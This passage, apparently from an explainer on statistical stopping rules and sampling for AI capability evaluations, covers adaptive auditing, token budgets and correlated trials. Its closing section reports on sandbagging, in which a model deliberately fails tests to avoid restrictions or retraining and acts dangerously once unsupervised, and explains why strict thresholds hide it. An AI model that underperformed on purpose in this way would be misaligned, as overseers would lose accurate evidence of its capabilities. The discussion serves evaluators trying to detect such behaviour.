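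Their adaptive auditor did not know which questions belonged to which subject. After each result, it retrained a small neural network to predict the model's score from the text of a question. It then tested the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, or explored more widely if those predictions were not below 85%. This auditor found the failure modes much more often than an auditor that sampled evenly across known subgroups, or one that learned where to look from 30 separate trials and then stopped learning. Those two auditors often passed models that had a failure mode. The version with both refinements was the most powerful.

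The paper's headline figure of about 20 observations comes from a stronger auditor than any of these, one that already knew where the failure mode was. It needed 15 to 25 trials, which agrees with the betting arithmetic, since the best bet against a subgroup with a true score of 60% reaches 20 units after roughly 16 trials. An evaluator with good prior knowledge, such as knowledge of a past incident, might match this speed, but one who starts without a suspicion should expect to need more trials.

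When the simulated model had no failure mode, no method reported one, and the better auditors took longer to pass it. A quick pass is therefore poor evidence of robustness, since the auditor may just have been looking in the wrong places.

The other main experiment used a working system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. With the target at 83%, the system would have passed a test of its average, although 11 of the categories were below the target. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

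### What counts as a subgroup

Zhou and colleagues' definition of a failure mode is broader than these examples suggest, because any large enough set of questions can be one, even if the questions have nothing in common. A model that always fails the same 1% of questions has a failure mode, because those questions and any other 4% together average at most 80%. An auditor that met the theorem's condition would therefore fail nearly every real model. The simulation avoids this problem by giving every question in the last version at least an 85% chance of a correct answer.

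A passed audit is therefore unlikely to certify a real model as robust on every subgroup. The method is more useful for showing that a weakness exists in a group the auditor can describe, such as graduate chemistry. Rejecting the model's null hypothesis does not identify which subgroup was below the target, so the auditor should test the described group on fresh questions before reporting the weakness.

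The guarantee also assumes the auditor draws at random from a subgroup of known size. A red team that writes its own prompts usually can't do this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure found this way may belong to a much smaller group than the definition requires, and that a pass then applies to the auditor's own mix of prompts. They tested only automated auditors, so it is still unknown how well the method works for human testers.

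### Using past models to choose questions

An evaluator who wants to estimate an average score can still choose questions adaptively if the probability of selecting each question is known. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses the results of earlier models to predict the new model's chance of passing each question. It then selects questions at random, favoring those whose outcome is hard to predict and, early in the run, those that reveal most about the new model. If the chances of passing were known exactly, the paper's rule would make a question with a 50% chance of a pass 2.3 times as likely to be selected as one with a 95% chance.

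Each trial's estimate of the model's score is the average prediction for the whole benchmark plus a correction. Suppose the average prediction is 60%, and the evaluator draws a question with a predicted chance of 30%. The model passes it, beating the prediction by 70 points. If that question was as likely to be drawn as any other, this trial's estimate is 60 + 70 = 130%. If it was twice as likely, the correction is halved and the estimate is 95%. A single estimate can be impossible, but the average of the estimates is right in expectation even if the predictions are poor. The corrections in AIVAT, the poker method, rely on the same logic.

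Wu and colleagues tested this on results for about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. When the historical results were complete, their method needed only 1,500 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to give an interval as narrow as their uniform sampling baseline gave with about 7,500. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

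The fivefold saving probably overstates the method's advantage. The paper's formula for the uniform baseline divides the number of passes by the planned number of trials, although the actual number varies. For a model that passes half its questions, this estimate has about twice the variance of an ordinary pass rate. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, with the strongest of several better baselines, and finds a saving of 1.8 to 2.4 times. That is still substantial for a team that tests hundreds of model variants on one benchmark.

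### Stopping an adaptive run early

These intervals are valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance, and their guarantee is asymptotic. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple exact interval after 1,200 questions would be ±157 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out any score between 0% and 100%.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026), a preliminary paper, builds confidence sequences for the same setting, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. It compares several rules for choosing questions on synthetic benchmarks, including a 500-question test where the true chances were known. No rule was best everywhere. With the paper's betting method, drawing every question with equal probability was competitive throughout and sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

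The reason is the size of the bets, as it was for the exact intervals in poker. The result of a question that is unlikely to come up gets a large weight, so the sceptic has to stake less. The default settings that Wu and colleagues recommend allow a question's probability to fall to a twentieth of its value under uniform sampling. By Hsu and Shekhar's formula, the largest permitted stake against a score of 50% is then about 14 times smaller, so wealth grows slowly.

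A second construction, based on likelihood ratios, tolerates uneven probabilities better but loses more when the predictions are wrong. Predictions were worst when the new model differed most from the earlier ones, and a model with a new capability is likely to differ in this way. These results come only from simulations, but they suggest that an evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time should start with uniform sampling and switch only if tests on past models show a gain.

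### Matching questions to the model's ability

Computerised adaptive tests for people choose questions using item response theory, which accounts for differences in difficulty. A question gives the most information about ability when the candidate has a 50% chance of passing it, and about a fifth as much when the chance is 95%. The test therefore chooses questions whose difficulty is close to the candidate's estimated ability, and stops when that estimate is precise enough.

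*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied adaptive testing to a bank of 2,815 medical questions. Under the strictest precision rule, the test stopped after 149 questions on average. After 50 questions, the typical error in the ability estimate was 0.40 when questions were chosen adaptively and 0.51 when they were chosen at random. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a random test would need about 80 questions to match the adaptive test's precision at 50.

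*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graded scores and to ranking several models. Testing stops when every pair of neighbours in the ranking is separated with 95% confidence, or when the budget runs out. If a pair is not yet separated, the next question usually goes to the cheaper model, since testing either one helps separate them.

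The method ranked four models at a time on five benchmarks, using difficulty estimates from 17 other models. With 2% of the items, it put about 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% when the same number of items was chosen at random. The orderings it marked as confident were correct 99% of the time.

The 2% reflects a fixed budget equivalent to 20 items per model, though, so it is weak evidence about the stopping rule. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the rule alone would have stopped at roughly 30 to 100 items per model. The method also reported 51% of pairs as ties, although only 26% were ties on the full benchmark. Its high accuracy on confident pairs therefore comes partly from leaving close pairs unranked.

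The stopping rule has weaker guarantees than the earlier sequential tests. Each pair of models has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false ordering among five equal models is about 18%, as Balkır and colleagues point out. The rule also involves peeking, because it applies the same 95% level after every item.

### When no calibrated bank exists

To calibrate the difficulty of a bank of test items, evaluators need answers to every item from a range of earlier models, scored the same way as the new test. Balkır and colleagues ran each of their 17 calibration models at four temperature settings, which control how random the answers are, so calibration took 68 full runs. They estimate that the method saves enough work to make up for the calibration after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset.

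The difficulty estimates must also carry over to new kinds of model. Balkır and colleagues tested this by calibrating on models from three developers and ranking models from three other developers. The adaptive method still beat choosing items at random on average. A fixed short list of the most informative items did well on most benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, it ranked the new models in nearly reverse order, with no sign that anything was wrong.

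Pilditch notes that new safety benchmarks have no such history. For dangerous capabilities, even a long history may not help. If every earlier model failed an item, its estimated difficulty is infinite, and capping the scale gives all such items the same value. The evaluator then cannot tell which of them a slightly stronger model would pass first, yet these are the items that would show a new capability.

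Results from a different benchmark can supply some of the missing information. Wu and colleagues predicted performance on GPQA from results on MMLU-Pro, matching questions by the similarity of their text, and gained at most a factor of 1.32 over uniform sampling. They expect no gain when no relevant information is available. When a method's requirements are not met, Ling and colleagues recommend broader random sampling, continued testing, or giving no verdict.

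For a new benchmark, the evaluator should draw items at random and rely on the stopping rule to reduce the amount of testing. The evaluator can also search for failures, as long as the trials from that search are left out of the average.

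## What if a model succeeds only rarely, or only with a larger budget?

For some dangerous capabilities, whether the model can do a task at all matters more than its average score on a benchmark. One verified success shows that it can, but a model that has failed 50 times may still succeed on the next attempt. Failures only put an upper limit on its success rate, and that limit applies only to the conditions of those trials, including how many tokens each attempt could use.

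### One success or 299 failures

If a model's success rate on a task is 1%, it fails n independent trials in a row with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who has seen 299 straight failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3 divided by the number of straight failures, or about 10% after 30 failures.

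Wald's test gives the same number, 299, if p0 is zero and p1 is 1%. A model that cannot do the task never passes, so one pass makes the log-likelihood ratio infinite and ends the test with "reached". Each failure lowers the log-likelihood ratio by 0.01005, and the 299th takes it below the lower limit of ln 0.05, or −2.996. The test takes about three trials on average for a model that succeeds 30% of the time, about 95 for a model at 1%, and all 299 for a model that cannot do the task.

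The test has no false alarms only if the scorer never passes a failed trial. A scorer that wrongly passes one trial in 1,000 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false success in 299 trials, so someone should read the transcript of a first success before acting on it. Requiring a second success is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. That rule suits their comparison of model generations, but a model with a 20% success rate would fail it about three times in four.

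Whether an upper bound of 1% on the success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts someone could afford. At a 1% success rate, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so a hundred would cost roughly $1,000. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in a row, or about $30,000 for a single task at that price.

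Spreading the trials over many tasks takes fewer trials than repeating every task many times, but it measures the average success rate rather than the rate on each task. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks has 71 items, with five attempts at each. A model that failed all 355 trials would have an average success rate below about 0.8% on those items. But if it had a 10% chance of solving one of them, it would fail all five attempts at that item 59% of the time.

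Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by government AI institutes and agencies, that uncertainty about the average success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task. Five more attempts still help detect rare successes. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, they raise the chance of seeing at least one success from 41% to 65%.

### A narrow interval around zero

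A precision-based stopping rule can end a test long before 299 failures. Suppose the evaluator stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. With Jeffreys' prior, a test with no successes stops after roughly 60 trials. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 55% chance of failing every trial up to that point.

The interval correctly places the rate between 0% and about 5%, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the task. A width rule treats a difference of a few points as equally unimportant everywhere on the scale, even though the difference between 0% and 1% can matter a lot to a decision about safeguards.

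With a 1-point target, the test runs for roughly 295 trials, and the chance that a model with a 1% success rate has no successes falls to 5%. Optstop's safeguard for weak models makes the same change of target. A model with a 0.1% success rate would still have a 74% chance of no successes, so the evaluator has to base the target on the lowest success rate that would matter.

### Three completions in ten attempts

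AISI has built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

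The first completion showed that the model could finish this range, so the other nine attempts were useful only for estimating its success rate. After ten attempts, that rate could still be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

An evaluator who only needs to show that a model can do a task can stop at the first success, but shouldn't then report a pass rate. If the model's true rate is 30%, successes divided by trials averages 52% under this stopping rule.

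The success rate matters if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. An attacker would need 1.5 attempts on average at a 65% success rate, and about 15 at 7%. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so failures only used up tokens. Defenders of a monitored network might well notice fourteen failed intrusions. AISI therefore limits its claim to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access.

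Counts from ten attempts also make comparisons difficult. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. If two models both had a true success rate a little under one half, their counts from ten attempts each would differ by at least as much as the two versions' counts about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those successes show that it can finish the second range, so no significance test is needed. They do not show that the earlier version could have done so with more attempts, because the two versions are different models.

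### Sampling and elicitation

All these limits describe a model in one set-up. Sampling, which means running more trials in that set-up, makes the estimate of the success rate more precise. Elicitation is the search for a set-up in which the model does better, with different prompts, better tools or more tokens per attempt. A stopping rule determines when to end sampling but not when to end elicitation.

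AISI reports, for example, that no model finished the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded only failures. After 300 failures, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 1%, which would have been correct for a 10-million-token limit.

Sequential tests make this problem worse because they finish soonest when a model looks weak. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At the smaller budget, Wald's test of 20% against 40% would need only about 13 trials on average to classify this model as "not reached". With 50 million tokens, the model's success rate would be in the middle of the indifference region between 20% and 40%.

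Refusals can have the same effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The model scored 0% because it refused all 117 trials before using any tools. By the arithmetic above, 117 failures put the success rate below 2.5%, but they don't measure what the model could do if someone got round the refusals.

### How much a larger budget adds

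In tests with the security company Irregular, published in March 2026, AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and recent models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it could not fully separate the effect of the models from that of the software around them, and that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

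McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to other fields in June 2026. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The budget increases varied widely, so the last column below divides each gain by the size of the budget increase on a logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
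|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

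McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the usual token limits would improve software engineering scores only a little. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench scores rose little mainly because the token limit was barely raised. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens, as were all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

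The scoring also favours larger budgets. Models could submit many answers, and a run counted as solved from its first correct one, so the measured success rate could never fall as the budget grew. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. An attacker gets such feedback by trying an exploit and seeing whether it works, but rarely gets it on questions of expert judgement.

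Budgets also affect estimates of the difficulty of tasks a model can complete. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI estimates that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Results on individual tasks are firmer evidence of the budget's effect. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time.

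AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for tracking progress because success rates without it are too high to compare models. That is a good reason to use a low limit when comparing models, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability needs a high one.

### When more tokens add nothing

Hitting the token limit is weak evidence that a larger limit would help. Seah and colleagues ran two unnamed open models on Cybench with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One of them, Model E, hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate.

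The transcripts suggest this was because Model E was using tokens without making progress. In 55% of its runs, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, compared with 4% for the other model, and in 29% it made the same tool call at least three times in a row. Seah and colleagues found that both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

A doubling is a small step on a logarithmic scale, so this result alone would not rule out gains from a twentyfold increase. But the flat curve from 1 million to 5 million tokens makes such gains unlikely for these models, and it fits AISI's finding that older models level off early.

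How much a larger budget helps also depends on the type of task. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench within $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% within $2.10. On a set of defensive investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### One long attempt or several short ones

One attempt with 50 million tokens uses as many tokens as 25 attempts with 2 million each. In AISI's illustration, the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time and each short one 5%. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short attempts produce at least one success 72% of the time, so they are the better way to find out whether it can do a given task. But the same 5% average could come from a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. In that case, repeating the short attempts won't solve any more tasks, and only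 longer attempts can. The evaluator has to look at results for each task to tell these situations apart.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the full budget, the ten short runs scored 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for the long run. On FrontierMath the gain was only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse with the short runs. On the three benchmarks where models use tools, the short runs scored higher than the long one only when the total budget was several million tokens or more.

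*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows the same crossover at a much smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80% of them when the best of several independent attempts counted and 58% when a single agent revised its work using feedback. With 5,000 tokens, the figures were 78% and 93%.

Very long attempts lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compared four coding agents with a simple baseline, the best result from repeated independent attempts. If one group has ten times as many of these attempts as another, the best result overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger group, whatever the task. An agent that improves faster than this baseline is making good use of its earlier work. Several of the four did so at smaller budgets, but in results pooled across all benchmarks, all four had fallen behind by the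 largest budgets. This may be because an agent commits early to one approach and finds it increasingly hard to abandon.

On a packing puzzle, the crossover came at 38 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. However, Liu and colleagues had to measure the whole curve for that puzzle first, and the curve for the whole benchmark would have given a different crossover. Their tasks also have graded scores, so every attempt gets some score. On a pass/fail task that needs 30 million tokens, splitting the budget into sessions shorter than that guarantees failure.

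### Where the saved trials should go

One verified success on a task shows that the model can do it, and longer attempts cannot change that. The evaluator can also stop if the model has already reached the decision threshold at a small budget. Longer attempts are worth paying for when the model has not yet reached the threshold and, in failed runs, is still trying new approaches when its tokens run out. If it is repeating itself, the money is better spent on fresh attempts or better tools.

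An evaluator can use one set of runs with a high limit to work out how often the model would have succeeded at any lower limit, because the log records when each success came. Seah, Kassianik and their colleagues used this method. It works if the model doesn't know its budget, as in Kassianik's tests, since a model that knew it had little time might work differently.

The zero-success arithmetic also applies when failed attempts get more tokens. Suppose 30 attempts have failed by 2.5 million tokens, and the evaluator lets them continue to 50 million. A single late success shows that the model has a capability the smaller limit missed. If none succeeds, then at 95% confidence, fewer than about 10% of attempts that fail by 2.5 million tokens would succeed by 50 million. The 30 runs would cost about $300 at AISI's average price, although failed runs tend to use more tokens than average.

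Savings from early stopping cover only part of this. Wald's test of 20% against 40% can end after 11 straight failures, where the fixed-sample test takes 54 trials. At 2.5 million tokens each, the 43 trials saved free enough tokens for two attempts at 50 million. If both failed, the success rate could still be as high as 78%, so the evaluator could not conclude "not reached" at the larger budget. When missing a capability would be much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator should budget for the long attempts from the start.

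AISI describes another guide from Irregular, cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that won't succeed. The budget that minimizes it is a sensible limit for measuring what a model can do economically, but that budget is undefined if the model has never succeeded. It can also be well below the budget at which the hardest tasks first become solvable.

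A better test for ruling out a capability is whether a large budget increase, tenfold rather than twofold, lets the model complete new tasks. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea. Even if the model completes no new tasks, the result covers only the prompts and tools the evaluator tried, and no stopping rule can give a confidence level for untried ones.

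## When do the statistical guarantees fail?

A stopping rule's error rates hold only if the trials meet the assumptions used to calculate them. Wald's test, for example, assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another. AI evaluations often violate these assumptions, such as when an evaluator runs one item ten times in a row, takes the items in file order, or tests a model that its developer updates halfway through. These problems can be fixed, but the fixes don't help if the model fails on purpose.

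### Repeats and related items

The within-item correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results of repeated trials on the same item are. It is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every item, and 1 if the model always passes some items and always fails the rest. With m repeats per item, n trials give as much information about the average success rate as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. The divisor is the design effect. For 200 items with ten repeats each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 trials give about as much information as 364 independent ones.

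| Repeats of each of 200 items | Worth in independent trials, ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 308 | 267 | 229 |
| 5 | 455 | 333 | 250 |
| 10 | 541 | 364 | 258 |
| Unlimited | 667 | 400 | 267 |

Measured correlations cover this whole range. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found lower correlations for agents, from 0.30 to 0.77, on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time.

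A sequential test that ignores this correlation stops too soon. Suppose an evaluator uses Wald's test to compare success rates of 20% and 40%, and runs all ten repeats of an item before starting the next. If the model's results on each item never vary, an item it can solve produces five straight passes and ends the test with "reached". If the model fails the first item, ten failures bring the log-likelihood ratio to −2.877, just short of the lower limit of −2.944, and the second item then determines the result. Although both error rates were set at 5%, the test therefore returns "reached" 36% of the time for a model that can solve 20% of the items, and "not reached" 36% of the time for a model that can solve 40%.

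Even at a correlation of 0.5, a model that averages 20% has a 16% chance of wrongly getting "reached" before the test moves past its first item. This assumes that success rates vary across items according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for this purpose.

The simplest fix is to run every item once before repeating any. This test needs about 30 trials, so with 200 items it would usually end before the first repeat. But a test to distinguish 20% from 25% takes about 380 trials on average, so it would have to repeat items.

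In that case the evaluator can treat the item, rather than the trial, as the unit, which requires only a small change to the betting test. The sceptic's ticket paid 2 after a pass and 0.75 after a failure. A ticket on a whole item can pay 0.75 + 1.25x, where x is the share of repeats the model passed. If the average success rate is 20%, this ticket pays 1 on average, however strongly the repeats are correlated. Passing all ten repeats of an item then doubles the sceptic's wealth, whereas ten separate tickets would have multiplied it by 1,024.

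Items can also be related to each other. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The questions therefore gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, which reduces the effective sample to around 130 and widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

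For each pair of related items, Miller's adjustment multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the usual variance. Provost and Wahed (2026) apply the same idea to interim looks in *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations*. They calculate group-sequential limits from a cluster-adjusted variance, without guessing the pattern of correlation. Their method assumes that the clusters arrive in random order.

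Such adjustments are least reliable at the first look, when the data contain few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that a nominal 5% test has an error rate of 8% to 12% with only 11 to 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals for small clustered benchmarks and found that they generally failed, except for a Bayesian model that included the clusters. Optstop's hierarchical model is also of this type.

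As with optstop's narrow interval on GPQA Diamond, the right fix depends on whether the score should describe the tested items or predict results on new ones. In the coding study, Zhou and colleagues found that an interval that treats all repeats as independent is about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for describing performance on the 99 tested problems. Repeats therefore help mainly when the score is meant to describe only the tested items.

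### The order in which results arrive

Wald's test can give the wrong answer when a benchmark's items are sorted by difficulty. Suppose a 200-item benchmark lists its 50 easiest items first, and a model passes half of these and 10% of the rest, for an overall success rate of 20%. A test of 20% against 40% will stop after about 16 trials, all on easy items, and almost always wrongly indicate that the model has reached 40%. Shuffling the items beforehand prevents this. If the benchmark has known difficulty levels, the evaluator can also give every batch the same mix of difficulties.

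Shuffling does not help if the evaluator runs many trials in parallel and counts results as they come back. Suppose the evaluator starts 50 runs at once on a model that succeeds 20% of the time. Successful runs take an hour, and failed runs continue to a five-hour limit. After the first hour, ten results are in, all passes. Wald's test would have stopped at the fifth. If the model fails quickly, perhaps because it refuses or gives up, the first results will understate its success rate.

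Reia and Fontanari (2026), in *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes*, calculated the size of this effect for physics simulations in which each processor starts a new run as soon as it finishes one. If an outcome with a true frequency of 25% takes a fifth as long as the alternative, it makes up 62.5% of the earliest results. Adding processors reduces random error but not the bias, because quick runs are overrepresented equally on every processor. The bias falls only as each processor completes more runs, and after ten runs each the outcome would still make up about 27% of results.

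AI developers see the same effect in training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that when a model generates training text in parallel, shorter sequences finish first and dominate the early batches. Developers can discard some of these sequences, but an evaluator who did so would lose genuine results. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) found little imbalance in two parallel training runs, where every task came up within two steps of the median. But this measures how often each task ran over the whole run, so it does not rule out an early surplus of quick outcomes.

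Clinical trials have a better remedy. *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2022) describes a trial of hospitalised Covid-19 patients in which doctors learned of a death at once but could classify survivors only after 90 days. An interim analysis of all known outcomes would have overstated the death rate. The simplest valid analysis counts only patients who entered at least 90 days earlier, whether they lived or died. More complex methods also use the partial information on recent patients.

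In the example of 50 runs, the evaluator would count only trials that started at least five hours ago. For a test that checks every result, the evaluator would process results in the order the trials started, holding back any that finish before earlier trials do. The verdict takes longer, but the evaluator waits at most one time limit for any result.

### Models, graders and agents that change

A developer can update a model behind an interface without telling the evaluator. The interface may also store answers and return the same one to a repeated question, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. Zhou and colleagues name both as possible violations of their assumptions and say they did not monitor for either.

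The betting test stays valid when the chance of a pass varies between trials, as long as that chance never exceeds 20% under the null hypothesis, given all the results so far. Consecutive repeats of one item break this condition, because a pass on an item makes another pass on it more likely.

If the model's chance of success changes during testing, the evaluator can draw only weaker conclusions. If the first sceptic's wealth reaches 20 units, the evaluator can conclude that the chance was above 20% at some point, but not that it still is. If the second sceptic, who bets against a rate of 40% or higher, reaches 20 units, the evaluator can conclude only that the chance was below 40% at some point.

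A verdict of "not reached" is therefore nearly worthless for an agent that keeps notes between attempts. Suppose such an agent fails 11 times while it works out the layout of a target network, but would succeed on most attempts after the twentieth. Wald's test stops at the eleventh failure with "not reached". To measure what a fresh agent can do, the evaluator should erase its memory and restore the environment after every attempt. If users will have the agent with its memory, the evaluator should count a series of, say, 30 attempts as one trial.

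*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) gives a more general method that allows any dependence among the results within a cluster, such as all the attempts in one series or all the questions about one passage. The clusters must still be independent, and the evaluator can update the evidence only when a cluster is complete. The exact version requires normally distributed outcomes, which pass/fail results are not. The other version is asymptotic, like the confidence sequence for poker, so it also needs a reasonable number of clusters before the first look.

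Revising a grader halfway through a test changes the measured success rate even if the model stays the same. The evaluator should rescore every saved answer, passes as well as failures, with the final version. If the results prompted the revision, starting again on new items is safer, because a grader tuned on the answers it scores can bias the result in either direction.

Asking a model to grade each answer many times does not make up for a poor grader. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt, and ten ratings of an answer provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. This supports the doubt about sequential querying of model judges, which treats each additional rating as independent evidence.

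An evaluator can't detect a silent model update by monitoring the questions, because they stay the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated the equivalent problem with about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring detected every change that altered the transactions' features but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

AI evaluators usually have scored answers within hours, so they can run a fixed set of items at the start and again at the end to check for drift. With 50 items, a success rate of 50% and a within-item correlation of 0.5, the rate has to move by about 20 points for this check to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Requesting a fixed version of the model is better, if the developer offers one. When comparing two models, evaluators can also alternate between them, so that a change in the grader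 or tools affects both.

### A model that fails on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to avoid restrictions or retraining. Suppose a model could succeed on 60% of trials but recognises every trial as a test and deliberately fails. Wald's test returns "not reached" after 11 trials. After 299 failures, the upper limit of 1% on its success rate is correct for trials it recognises as tests, but more such trials only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion about its ability.

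The choice of test matters more if the model sometimes fails to recognise a trial. If it fails to recognise one in ten, its measured success rate is 6%, and Wald's test still ends with "not reached" after about 13 trials on average. But the model has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 trials. Evaluators worried about sandbagging should therefore run more trials than the threshold test requires, and investigate any isolated success on a hard task.

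*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models the evaluation as a sequential game. An agent chooses one of five actions in each of 50 rounds, aiming for a high score. More dangerous actions score higher on average. The evaluators shut the agent down if its total score reaches a safety threshold; otherwise, it gets a further period without supervision. The paper shows that the best strategy is often to choose weaker actions during the evaluation and the most dangerous one afterwards. A longer unsupervised period makes the agent more cautious.

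Dyer and colleagues then propose a test that uses only the sequence of scores. Like Wald's test, it compares how well two hypotheses explain the results. One is that the agent plays the best deceptive strategy, and the other is that it is incapable and always takes the weakest action. They simulated 10,000 evaluations under each hypothesis. With a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the hypotheses almost perfectly, even when the unsupervised period was extremely long. With a threshold of 100 points, which allows at most one "extremely dangerous" answer in 50, the test was almost useless once the unsupervised period reached 100 rounds.

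The likely reason is that a lenient threshold leaves the deceptive agent room to score points, which exposes it, while a strict one forces it to behave like an incapable agent. This is discouraging because evaluators have the most reason to set strict thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities.

The result supports the claim that a real system has a reason to underperform if it knows the threshold, values what comes after the test and plans well, and that its scores alone may not reveal the underperformance. The simulations involved no language models, so they do not show that any existing model meets these conditions. The test also had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given an exact model of how both kinds of agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent aware of the test might hide its ability in a more sophisticated way.

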